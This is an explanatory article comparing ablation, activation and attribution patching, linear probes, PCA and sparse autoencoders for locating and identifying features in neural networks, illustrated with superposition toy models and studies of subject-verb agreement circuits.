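# Choosing between ablation, linear probes, PCA and sparse autoencoders to locate and identify features in neural networks

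## Features, superposition and the four questions

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often want to find where and in what form a network represents some property of the input, such as the language of a sentence or the presence of a dog in a photograph. They commonly use four families of tools for this. In ablation, they replace part of the network's internal state with an uninformative value and measure how the network's behaviour changes. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a labelled concept from the internal state. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the state varies most. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use each tool to answer a different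 question, and the answers can differ greatly when a network represents more properties than its internal state has dimensions.

### Activations and components

A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, and that list, treated as a vector, is the activation for the given input. Language models cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation for every token at every layer. Most of them are transformers, in which one running vector per token, the residual stream, connects the layers. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, walk through the arithmetic for Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers and a stream of 512 numbers. At each layer the update is a plain sum:

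new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Only attention moves information between tokens' streams. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Since every layer adds to the stream, a late activation mixes contributions from all the earlier layers.

A network's components are its built-in parts: whole layers, attention heads (the parallel units within the attention part of a layer) and neurons (single coordinates, usually those inside an MLP). The language model Pythia-1b has 16 layers with eight heads and 8,192 MLP neurons in each, which makes 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons. Anyone with the code can list these components, but not the properties that the network has learned to represent, because those come out of training.

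### Features as directions

Such a property is called a feature, though the term is hard to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It was written with the third in mind but does not commit to it. More than two years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) still found no satisfying formal definition.

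The working assumption is more definite. It holds that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation h is a weighted sum of such directions:

h = x1·w1 + x2·w2 + x3·w3 + …

Here w1 is the direction of the first feature and x1 is its strength on the current input, which is zero if the feature is absent. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect features to be represented as directions. A typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so a neuron can detect a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. A nonlinear code would take several layers to decode.

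Researchers disagree about how many concepts correspond to directions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that some concepts do, from a strong claim, that all do, and cite work that refutes the strong claim for some models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes quantities that vary along curved surfaces and concepts that occupy several dimensions at once. A single direction can at best partially describe these. The weak claim is enough to justify looking for directions, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the concept is missing.

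### Finding the place and finding the direction

Grammatical number is a simple example. A competent language model predicts "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". To do this, it must detect whether the subject is singular or plural and carry that information past the misleading noun "cabinet". Localisation means finding the layer, token position or component that detects or carries the information. Identification means finding the direction that represents number and stating what it means.

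Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, both located and identified a feature for subject number in Google's Gemma 2B. They used pairs of sentences that differ in the subject's number and copied activations from one run into the other, a technique known as patching. In early layers, copying the activation at the subject noun shifted the predicted verb. At layer 13 the information moved to the last token, where one attention head had the largest effect. Patching located the head but did not show what it writes, so they collected its outputs over the whole dataset and found that singular and plural sentences separate along a single direction. When they added this direction, found on English text, to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, the predicted verb became plural. Subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects made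 the verb singular.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced one route for grammatical number in Pythia-1b through 18 neurons and a single attention head, then narrowed the head's contribution to one dimension out of 256. Swapping that dimension between paired sentences shifted verb preference about 71% as much as swapping the subject itself; swapping the head's whole output shifted it 68% as much. Yao and colleagues do not consider this route the complete mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number.

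A feature's location can also change during training. Early in the training of Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's grammatical number. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, although the model had already mastered agreement by step 2,000. The location can also change within a single pass through a network. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao (2023) found that in BERT, an older language model, the encoding of number starts at the subject's position and ends at the verb's. An answer to "where" should therefore specify a layer and a token position, and also a training step if the model is still being trained.

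Identifying a feature also carries the risk of giving it the wrong name. A direction that separates singular from plural could represent "singular versus plural", or only whether "plural" is present. Solinsky and Pakhomov removed plural features from plural subjects in Pythia-70m and got singular verbs. Intervening on the corresponding singular features had less effect, and they conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. The ten neurons that Yao and colleagues found at the subject position fit this reading, because they fire strongly on plural nouns but about as weakly on singular nouns as on words that are not nouns.

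### Superposition and interference

A 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. A language model can presumably use far more features than that. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. Shi and colleagues also require that some decoder be able to recover the features to a stated accuracy, since overlapping directions might otherwise mean only that information has been lost.

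Overlap has a cost. Suppose all directions have length 1 and a later layer reads the first feature by projecting the activation onto w1. The result is

h·w1 = x1 + x2·(w2·w1) + x3·(w3·w1) + …

Everything after x1 is interference, the contribution of other features whose directions are not at right angles to w1. The individual terms are small in high-dimensional spaces. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of directions almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the dimension. The largest overlap among n directions in d dimensions is at least the square root of (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), a classical result called the Welch bound. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is only 0.03.

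Small interference terms still add up if many features are active at once, but sparsity makes this rare. A feature that is active on one token in a hundred interferes with neighbouring features only on those tokens. Two such features, if independent, are both active on one token in ten thousand. Most of the time there is little interference, and a nonlinear step can remove much of what remains.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this trade-off on its own. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the networks represented the two most important in one dimension each and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, the networks kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%,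 they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Purely linear networks kept only as many features as they had dimensions, however sparse the features were. These results establish that superposition can occur, but it is less certain how well it describes large trained models. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

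Superposition would explain why some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov recount two examples from ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. A neuron is one axis of activation space, and its activation changes with every feature whose direction has a component along that axis. If there are more features than axes, at least one neuron must respond to several features.

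A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features at right angles, each on its own neuron, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back gives each feature its own neuron again. Chance differences in initialisation can also put several features on one neuron, even when the network has neurons to spare. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

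The choice of axes also matters. Inside an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. There is no similar reason to expect features to line up with the coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate it and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing what the model computes.

### Three features in two dimensions

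A model small enough to work out by hand makes these points exact. It has an activation of two numbers and three features, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (−1/2, 0.866), f3 = (−1/2, −0.866)

Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and has strength 1 when active. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, so there are eight cases.

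| Active features | Activation | Probability | With p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | (1 − p)³ | 85.7% |
| f1 | (1, 0) | p(1 − p)² | 4.5% |
| f2 | (−1/2, 0.866) | p(1 − p)² | 4.5% |
| f3 | (−1/2, −0.866) | p(1 − p)² | 4.5% |
| f1 and f2 | (1/2, 0.866) | p²(1 − p) | 0.24% |
| f1 and f3 | (1/2, −0.866) | p²(1 − p) | 0.24% |
| f2 and f3 | (−1, 0) | p²(1 − p) | 0.24% |
| all three | (0, 0) | p³ | 0.01% |

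The overlap between any two directions is −1/2. Its absolute value equals the Welch bound for three directions in two dimensions, so no other arrangement has a smaller maximum overlap. Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets by dividing its squared length by its total squared overlap with all features, including itself. Here, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two thirds of a dimension.

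Any two features together give the exact opposite of the third. All three together give the origin, as does the empty input, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three vectors for red, green and blue, with strengths anywhere between 0 and 1. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) then has the same vector, (1/3, 0), as a salmon (full red, two thirds each of green and blue). The ambiguity disappears if at most two colours may be present. In the on/off version, sparsity makes the ambiguity rare. With p = 0.05, about 95% of the inputs that contain any features contain exactly one.

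No choice of axes can give even one of the three features a coordinate to itself. Suppose an axis u responds to f1 alone. Then u must be at right angles to both f2 and f3. Those two point in different directions and together span the plane, so the only vector at right angles to both is zero, which responds to nothing. The same argument holds for f2 and f3, so every axis responds to at least two of the three features. For f1, f2 and f3 respectively, the horizontal axis gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the vertical axis gives 0, 0.866 and −0.866. A rotation therefore cannot remove the polysemanticity here, unlike in the example of Shi and colleagues.

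### Four questions

Faced with activations like these, a researcher may want to know several things, and each tool suits one of them.

| Tool | Question | Needs concept labels? | Intervenes on the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Does behaviour depend on this part? | No, but needs a measure of behaviour | Yes |
| Linear probe | Can this concept be read here? | Yes | No |
| PCA | Where do activations vary most? | No | No |
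| Sparse autoencoder | Which sparse directions compose this activation? | No | No |

The last column follows *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), which calls a method causal if it changes part of the model or its input and compares the outcomes. The paper classes probes and sparse autoencoders as correlational. PCA is correlational too, since like them it only describes activations the network has already produced. A researcher can then intervene along a direction found by any of the three, but that is a separate experiment.

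The methods also differ in where they start, which the labels column doesn't show. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research that starts with a concept and looks for the matching part of the network from research that starts with the parts and looks for their roles. Probing is the first kind. A probe trained on sentences marked singular or plural returns a direction for that contrast even if the network itself marks only the plural. PCA and sparse autoencoders start with the activations and return unnamed directions. In Pythia-70m, Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders found separate features for a plural noun, a plural subject of the main clause and an upcoming plural verb, and the researchers had to work out that all three concerned grammatical number.

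## What ablation shows about where a behaviour is computed

An ablation experiment starts with a behaviour, a number that measures it and a component whose output the researcher will replace.

### One experiment from start to finish

Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test because the sentences come in pairs, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have", and "The secretary near the cars", which calls for "has". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with 300 such pairs for each sentence type and kept another 40 for evaluation.

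A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The metric here is the logit difference:

m = logit of "have" − logit of "has"

Subtracting one form's logit from the other's cancels anything that makes both forms more likely. The logit difference also shrinks when the model becomes less confident but keeps the same top answer, a change that a count of correct answers would miss.

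To test one attention head, a researcher takes the following steps. The numbers are invented.

1. Run the network on the plural sentence and save every component's output. The metric is 3.
2. Run it on the singular sentence and save the outputs again. The metric is −3.
3. Run the plural sentence once more, but overwrite the head's output with the one saved from the singular sentence. All later layers compute as usual from the altered stream. The metric is now 1.
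4. Subtract the normal score from the altered one: 1 − 3 = −2.

The result is the head's indirect effect on this pair. For a component c, an input x and a second input x′, the formula is

IE(c) = m(x, with c set to c(x′)) − m(x)

where c(x′) is the component's output on x′. Researchers average it over many pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reverses the subtraction, so that helpful components get positive scores, and allows any reference value in place of c(x′).

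In this example, the head accounts for two of the six points of difference between the two sentences. The effects of all the heads may not add up to six, because the later layers are nonlinear and each head's effect depends on the other heads.

Token position matters too, so Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions as two separate units. They examined a circuit of 500 such units for sentences like the one about the secretaries. At the subject and the preposition after it, they mostly found neurons in middle layers that track the subject's number. At the last noun before the verb, they found neurons in very late layers that track the number of the coming verb. Hao found the same movement from subject to verb in BERT.

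### What to put in place of the normal output

Ablating a head means replacing its output, and the choice of replacement can change the result a great deal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that later layers need. The replacement itself causes the other kind, which they call spoofing. It may carry false information, so that the network processes the input as if it were a different one, or it may create a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the component matters.

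| Replacement | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | May lie far from anything the component normally outputs |
| Mean | Average output over a dataset | May match no real output |
| Resample | Output on a random other input | Often contradicts the rest of the current input |
| Counterfactual | Output on a matched input | Needs matched pairs, and tests only what differs within a pair |
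| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | Needs training for each component and task |

In the three-feature model from the previous section, replacing part of an activation can easily create an impossible state. The three directions sum to zero, so the mean activation is (0, 0) and mean ablation is the same as zero ablation. Suppose that only f2 is active and a researcher sets the second coordinate to zero. The activation changes from (−1/2, 0.866) to (−1/2, 0), which none of the eight possible cases produces. Zero is by far the most common value of the second coordinate, but it never occurs with −1/2 in the first. If the researcher instead copies the second coordinate from an input with only f3 active, the result is (−1/2, −0.866). This is the normal activation for f3, so a later layer would treat the input as if only f3 were active.

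Optimal ablation looks for the constant a that minimises

average over inputs of L(output with c set to a, normal output)

where the loss L measures the distance between the two outputs. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average. Such a method draws its values from some fixed collection, and the average loss over a collection can't be lower than the loss of the best single value. Any further damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore be spoofing, since those methods delete no more information than the constant does.

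Li and Janson measured this excess on indirect-object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component of GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did only 33% of the damage done by mean ablation, 18% of that done by resample ablation and 11% of that done by zero ablation, so most of the damage the older methods measured was an artefact of the replacement. The methods also ranked components differently, with a rank correlation with counterfactual ablation of 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

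A counterfactual value is the component's output on a matched sentence. Because the two sentences are nearly identical, the value fits well with the model's other activations, but it also keeps much of the component's original information. A head that detects that a verb should come next gives the same output for "secretary" and "secretaries", so swapping its output has no effect even if the model can't produce a verb without it. Counterfactual values are therefore better for testing whether a head carries grammatical number, while mean or optimal ablation is better for testing whether the model needs the head at all. Counterfactual values also can't be used for the many behaviours that have no obvious matched input.

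### Removing from a good run and restoring into a bad one

The steps above damage a run that gives the right answer. A researcher can also start from the singular sentence, where the model gives "has" a higher probability than "have", and insert the head's output from the plural sentence to see whether this restores "have". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first approach noising, which tests whether a component is necessary, and the second denoising, which tests whether it is sufficient.

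Noising and denoising can give conflicting results when several components contribute to a behaviour. Suppose two heads both carry the subject's number and either is enough to produce "have". Noising one head changes nothing, because the other still works, but denoising either one restores "have". If the model instead needs both heads, noising one breaks the behaviour and denoising one restores nothing. A researcher who ran only one of the tests would miss both heads in one of these cases.

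*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that every single patch can flip a decision that no single ablation flips. A small example makes this plausible. Two components each contribute −1/2 to a score, and the model answers "no" because the total is negative. Deleting either one leaves −1/2, so the answer is still "no". If one of them contributes +1 on another input, patching in that value raises the total to +1/2, and the answer becomes "yes". Deletion removes a component's current contribution, while patching adds the difference between its contributions on two inputs, and either can be large when the other is small.

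*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that restoring can also create mismatched states, because the value from the good run may not be compatible with the context of the bad one. The book recommends combining patching with ablation, trying new families of prompts and patching unrelated states as a control.

### Scoring a whole circuit

A circuit is a small set of components, or of connections between them, that is supposed to carry out a behaviour. To test one, researchers keep the circuit C intact, ablate everything else in the model M and compute its faithfulness:

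faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the score of the intact model, m(C) is the score when only the circuit works normally, and m(∅) is the score with everything ablated. A faithful circuit scores 1. Arora and colleagues also measure completeness, using the same formula but ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. The ideal score is then 0, since a higher value means that the remaining components can still produce some of the behaviour.

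Faithfulness scores from different papers are often hard to compare, because m(∅) depends on the replacement value. In the agreement example, replacing everything with values from the singular sentence gives an m(∅) of −3, so a circuit that scores 2.4 has a faithfulness of 5.4/6, or 0.9. With mean ablation, m(∅) might be 0, meaning no preference, and a circuit score of 2.4 would then give a faithfulness of 2.4/3, or 0.8.

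A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on which edges, or connections from one component's output to another's input, count as part of it. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two conventions. One keeps only the edges that the search selected. The looser one keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, and it raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

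Arora and colleagues also found that the choice of units matters. Their circuits were about a hundred times smaller when they used the coordinates inside the MLP, where the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, instead of the coordinates of its output. With a good scoring method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on agreement.

### Attribution patching, the gradient shortcut

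Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. For the neurons of Pythia-1b this would mean about 131,000 runs per sentence pair, even without separating token positions. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

IE(c) ≈ (c(x′) − c(x)) · gradient of m with respect to c, taken at x

The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes with each coordinate of c. Multiplying it by the actual change in c estimates the change in the metric, assuming that rate stays constant. This takes one forward pass for each of the two inputs and a single backward pass to compute the gradients for every component.

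Attribution patching is accurate only if the metric changes at a constant rate as the activation changes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared it with exact patching for the edges of a small model that completes Python documentation. Its estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. When the researchers gradually moved the edge with the largest error from one value to the other, the metric changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so extrapolating from the initial rate overestimated the total change.

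Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the gradient over several points along the way. Suppose the metric changes by 2t − t² when the component has moved a fraction t of the distance. The true effect, at t = 1, is 1. The slope at the start is 2, so attribution patching gives 2. At t = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 the slopes are 1.8, 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and their average is 1. Researchers usually use about five or ten points, each of which requires another backward pass. One version moves the input embeddings from x′ to x and lets all the components change together. Another moves the component's own activation, which follows the formula more closely but takes more compute, because each layer needs its own passes.

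Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching, can fail in large models. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared the two methods on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect-object identification. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between them was 0.006. The researchers attribute this to noisy gradients and, in the residual stream, also to the normalisation step, which rescales the whole stream and so makes the linear approximation inaccurate. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), treats the normalisation factor and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. This raised the correlation to 0.956 with the same amount of computation, although the gains for attention outputs were smaller.

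Even a rough estimate can be useful for ranking edges. Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the highest estimates and compared them with circuits that people had worked out by hand. On two of three tasks, this recovered the known edges better than ACDC, an automated search that uses exact patching. They recommend using gradients first to discard most of the network, then applying exact patching to what remains.

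### The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested such methods on models and tasks they chose themselves. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released that year, set common conditions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's design and a competition based on it. The benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding concepts inside activations. The circuit track uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The benchmark leaves out any task on which a model is less than 75% accurate.

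Each method ranks the edges or components of a model by importance. The benchmark uses each ranking to build nine circuits, which keep between 0.1% and 50% of the network, and replaces everything outside each circuit with counterfactual values. It then plots faithfulness against circuit size. The main score is the area between this curve and a horizontal line at 1, so 0 is best. A second score, the area under the curve, rewards circuits that favour the right answer. It can exceed 1, because leaving out components that work against the right answer can make a circuit favour that answer more strongly than the full model does.

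The benchmark's original results include these main scores:

| Method | Object identification, GPT-2 | Object identification, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution, mean values | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Edge attribution, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, moving inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
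| Integrated gradients, moving activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

All the methods except the random ranking and the mean-value method use counterfactual values. On GPT-2, using them instead of means improved edge attribution's score from 0.28 to 0.03. Part of this advantage comes from the test, which also ablates with counterfactual values and so resembles the conditions of the search. Constants learned as in optimal ablation did no better than means, scoring 0.29, although the benchmark learned them in a way that takes less compute than the one Li and Janson proposed for circuits.

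Exact patching has the best score on GPT-2 but does badly on Qwen. It was so slow that the benchmark ran it on fewer examples, which makes its averages noisier. It also measures each edge alone, whereas testing a circuit involves removing thousands of edges together. If two edges can substitute for each other, removing either one has almost no effect, so both rank low even though removing both destroys the behaviour. Scoring edges one at a time can't fully explain the poor Qwen result, because the gradient methods do this too. A method that learns which edges to keep as a group matched the best gradient methods on GPT-2 but scored 0.20 on the colour questions.

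Integrated gradients did not always improve on the plain shortcut either, so a better estimate of each separate effect evidently doesn't guarantee a better circuit. On Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report averages over five tasks of 0.08 for edge attribution with counterfactual values, 0.10 for integrated gradients over inputs and 0.16 for integrated gradients over activations. Their own version of relevance patching also reached 0.08.

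The 2025 competition brought further improvements. One team removed edges whose scores switched between positive and negative across examples. Its method scored 0.02 on object identification in GPT-2 and 0.01 in Qwen, but did worse than plain edge attribution on the colour questions in Llama 3.1, with 0.45 against 0.09. Another team combined the scores of several methods and reached 0.04 on the colour questions in Qwen. By this measure, object identification in small models is nearly solved, but the methods' scores still differ on harder tasks.

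### Why a small drop does not prove that a component is unimportant

Ablation measures how a network behaves after part of it is disabled, and the rest of the network may respond to the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents a case in which a later layer took over the function of an ablated layer of attention heads. Earlier work on indirect-object identification had described the same phenomenon as backup behaviour. This compensation makes two measures of a component's importance differ. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit of the answer, while the total effect, which ablation measures, also includes the reactions of later layers.

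The gap between a component's direct effect on the output and the drop when it is ablated measures self-repair. If a head normally adds 2 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later layers have made up for the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this measurement for every attention head in Pythia-1B, over a million tokens of the model's training data. It focuses on the 2% of tokens where each head has its largest direct effect, to avoid mistaking noise for repair. Many heads in later layers show self-repair, but it is imperfect and usually leaves a small, noticeable drop. Researchers should therefore be careful about discarding components whose ablation has a small effect. Ablating suspected substitutes together, or restoring the component's normal activation in a corrupted run, can reveal a role that a single ablation hides.

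Redundancy also means a search can return different circuits for the same behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task in which the model must repeat a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how often the tokens appeared in the training data. The circuits differed between rare and common tokens, and also between repeated searches within the same frequency group. But edges found for one group also helped with the others, and in every model larger than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement had similar results.

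They also checked that their method could find a real difference. In small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, it detected two circuits that did different things. The similarity across token frequencies is therefore unlikely to result from a failure of the test, though this does not rule out differences between token positions or between features within a component. A circuit found by ablation is one set of parts that is enough for the behaviour, but other sets may be enough too.

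### Why a large drop does not identify a feature

Superposition creates the opposite problem. The two coordinates of the three-feature model can stand for two neurons, and deleting each of them in turn gives these activations:

| Active feature | Normal activation | Second neuron deleted | First neuron deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| f2 | (−1/2, 0.866) | (−1/2, 0) | (0, 0.866) |
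| f3 | (−1/2, −0.866) | (−1/2, 0) | (0, −0.866) |

Ablating the second neuron makes f2 and f3 identical, so any behaviour that depends on telling them apart fails. The drop in performance would be the same whether the behaviour needed f2, f3 or the contrast between them. Ablating the first neuron makes f1 identical to an empty input, while f2 and f3 keep 75% of their squared length and end up pointing in opposite directions. If the metric is general, such as how well the model predicts text, the drop combines the loss of f1 with the distortion of f2 and f3 and doesn't show how much each contributed.

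In the same model, a counterfactual can hide a neuron's role. Since f2 and f3 have the same first coordinate, copying that coordinate from an f3 input into an f2 input changes nothing. The first neuron's indirect effect is therefore zero, even though it accounts for a quarter of the squared length of f2.

Large models show a related lack of specificity. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect-object identification and science questions, in five models. Each circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. On most tasks, ablating this circuit hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, but ablating another task's circuit hurt almost as much. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points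 more than ablating other tasks' circuits when the circuits were found with integrated gradients, and by 5.4 points more when they were found with relevance patching.

Different tasks shared most of their components, and many of these were whole MLP blocks. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the circuits found with integrated gradients. Each block contains thousands of neurons and can carry many features at once. Superposition and general processing that every task needs may both contribute to the overlap, but the ablations can't separate their effects.

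The circuits also depended on the scoring method. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task than circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, but less consistent across examples. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit damaged performance on that task far more than ablating any other task's circuit did. However, the neurons that recurred across examples typically made up only 3.9% of each example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. In a circuit for addition, for example, most of the neurons change from one sum to the next, so a list of them describes the computation of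 a particular sum better than it describes addition in general.

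## What linear probes show about what can be read from an activation

Ablation can't single out one feature when several share a neuron. A researcher can use a linear probe to test for one chosen concept at a time, by checking whether a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates separates examples with the concept from those without it.

### Training a probe

Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a set of course notes on interpretability methods, gives the basic recipe. For grammatical number in Pythia-70m, it comes to this:

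1. Collect sentences and label each one singular (0) or plural (1), with about as many of one as of the other.
2. Run the network and save the activation h at one layer and one token position, such as the last token before the verb. The network's own weights stay fixed.
3. Divide the sentences into training, validation and test sets.
4. Fit a logistic regression on the training set.
5. Score the test set, then repeat the procedure at the other layers.

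The regression turns an activation into a probability:

P(plural) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training looks for the weights w and the offset b that minimise

average of −log P(correct label) + α·|w|²

The second term, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, with its strength α chosen using the validation set. The vector w has as many coordinates as the activation, so it is also a direction in activation space.

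A common test score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen plural sentence gets a higher w·h than a randomly chosen singular one, so it doesn't depend on where the researcher puts the threshold. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Some studies instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

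Related examples have to stay on the same side of the train/test split. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes an earlier study that built several rows of data from each source item and then split the rows at random. Rows from the same item ended up in both the training and test sets, which inflated the results. Testing 32 layers and reporting the best test score can also inflate results, because the best score is partly luck. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring the chosen probe on another, in five rotations.

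### Probes on three overlapping features

In the three-feature model, no axis responds to f1 alone, but a probe can still detect f1 almost perfectly. The table gives the scores of two probes on all eight cases. One points along f1, and the other, for the concept "f1 or f2", points along −f3, a direction that follows from the model's symmetry.

| Active features | Score along f1 | Score along −f3 |
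|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| f1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| f2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| f3 | −1/2 | −1 |
| f1 and f2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| f1 and f3 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| f2 and f3 | −1 | −1/2 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the first probe errs only when all three features are active, which happens for one input in 8,000 at p = 0.05. Interference changes the score, but rarely by enough to move it across the threshold.

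With the same threshold, the second probe is right whenever at most one feature is active, and also when f1 and f2 are active together. It gets the other three combinations wrong, but they make up only 0.49% of inputs, so its accuracy is 99.5%. Yet −f3 is not the direction of any feature, and the model has no feature for "f1 or f2". A probe can therefore accurately detect a distinction that the network doesn't represent as a separate feature.

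No linear probe can reliably detect a third concept, "at least one feature is active". The empty input is at the origin, which is the average of the three feature directions, so no line can separate the origin from all three. At p = 0.05, the best possible AUROC for a linear probe is 0.65. The activation's length, which is a nonlinear function of the activation, gives the right answer except when all three features are active. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a negative result as weak evidence of absence because it concerns only linear readout at the chosen place. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) adds that a null result is informative only if the dataset was large enough to detect the difference.

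### What a profile over layers shows

Plotting probe scores against layers gives a layer profile. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured one for truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B, using true and false answers to the same questions. At each layer they also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activation to change the output. They used the mean difference (the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones) and measured how much adding it raised the model's preference for the true answer.

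| Layer (of 32) | Probe AUROC | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.46 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.07 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.01 |

The probe's score barely falls after layer 14, while the steering effect almost disappears. At layer 28, the activation still separates true from false answers, but pushing it along the difference between them does almost nothing. The steering figures are only roughly comparable across layers because the researchers set the size of the push separately for each one, but the gap between the probe and steering results is too large for that to matter much.

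Probe accuracy is likely to plateau across layers, because information that an early layer writes to the residual stream stays readable until later layers cancel or obscure it. A high score at layer 20 may therefore reflect computation at layer 8. The steepest rise in accuracy is a better clue than the peak to where the network computes a concept, although accuracy can also rise at a layer that only converts existing information into a linearly readable form.

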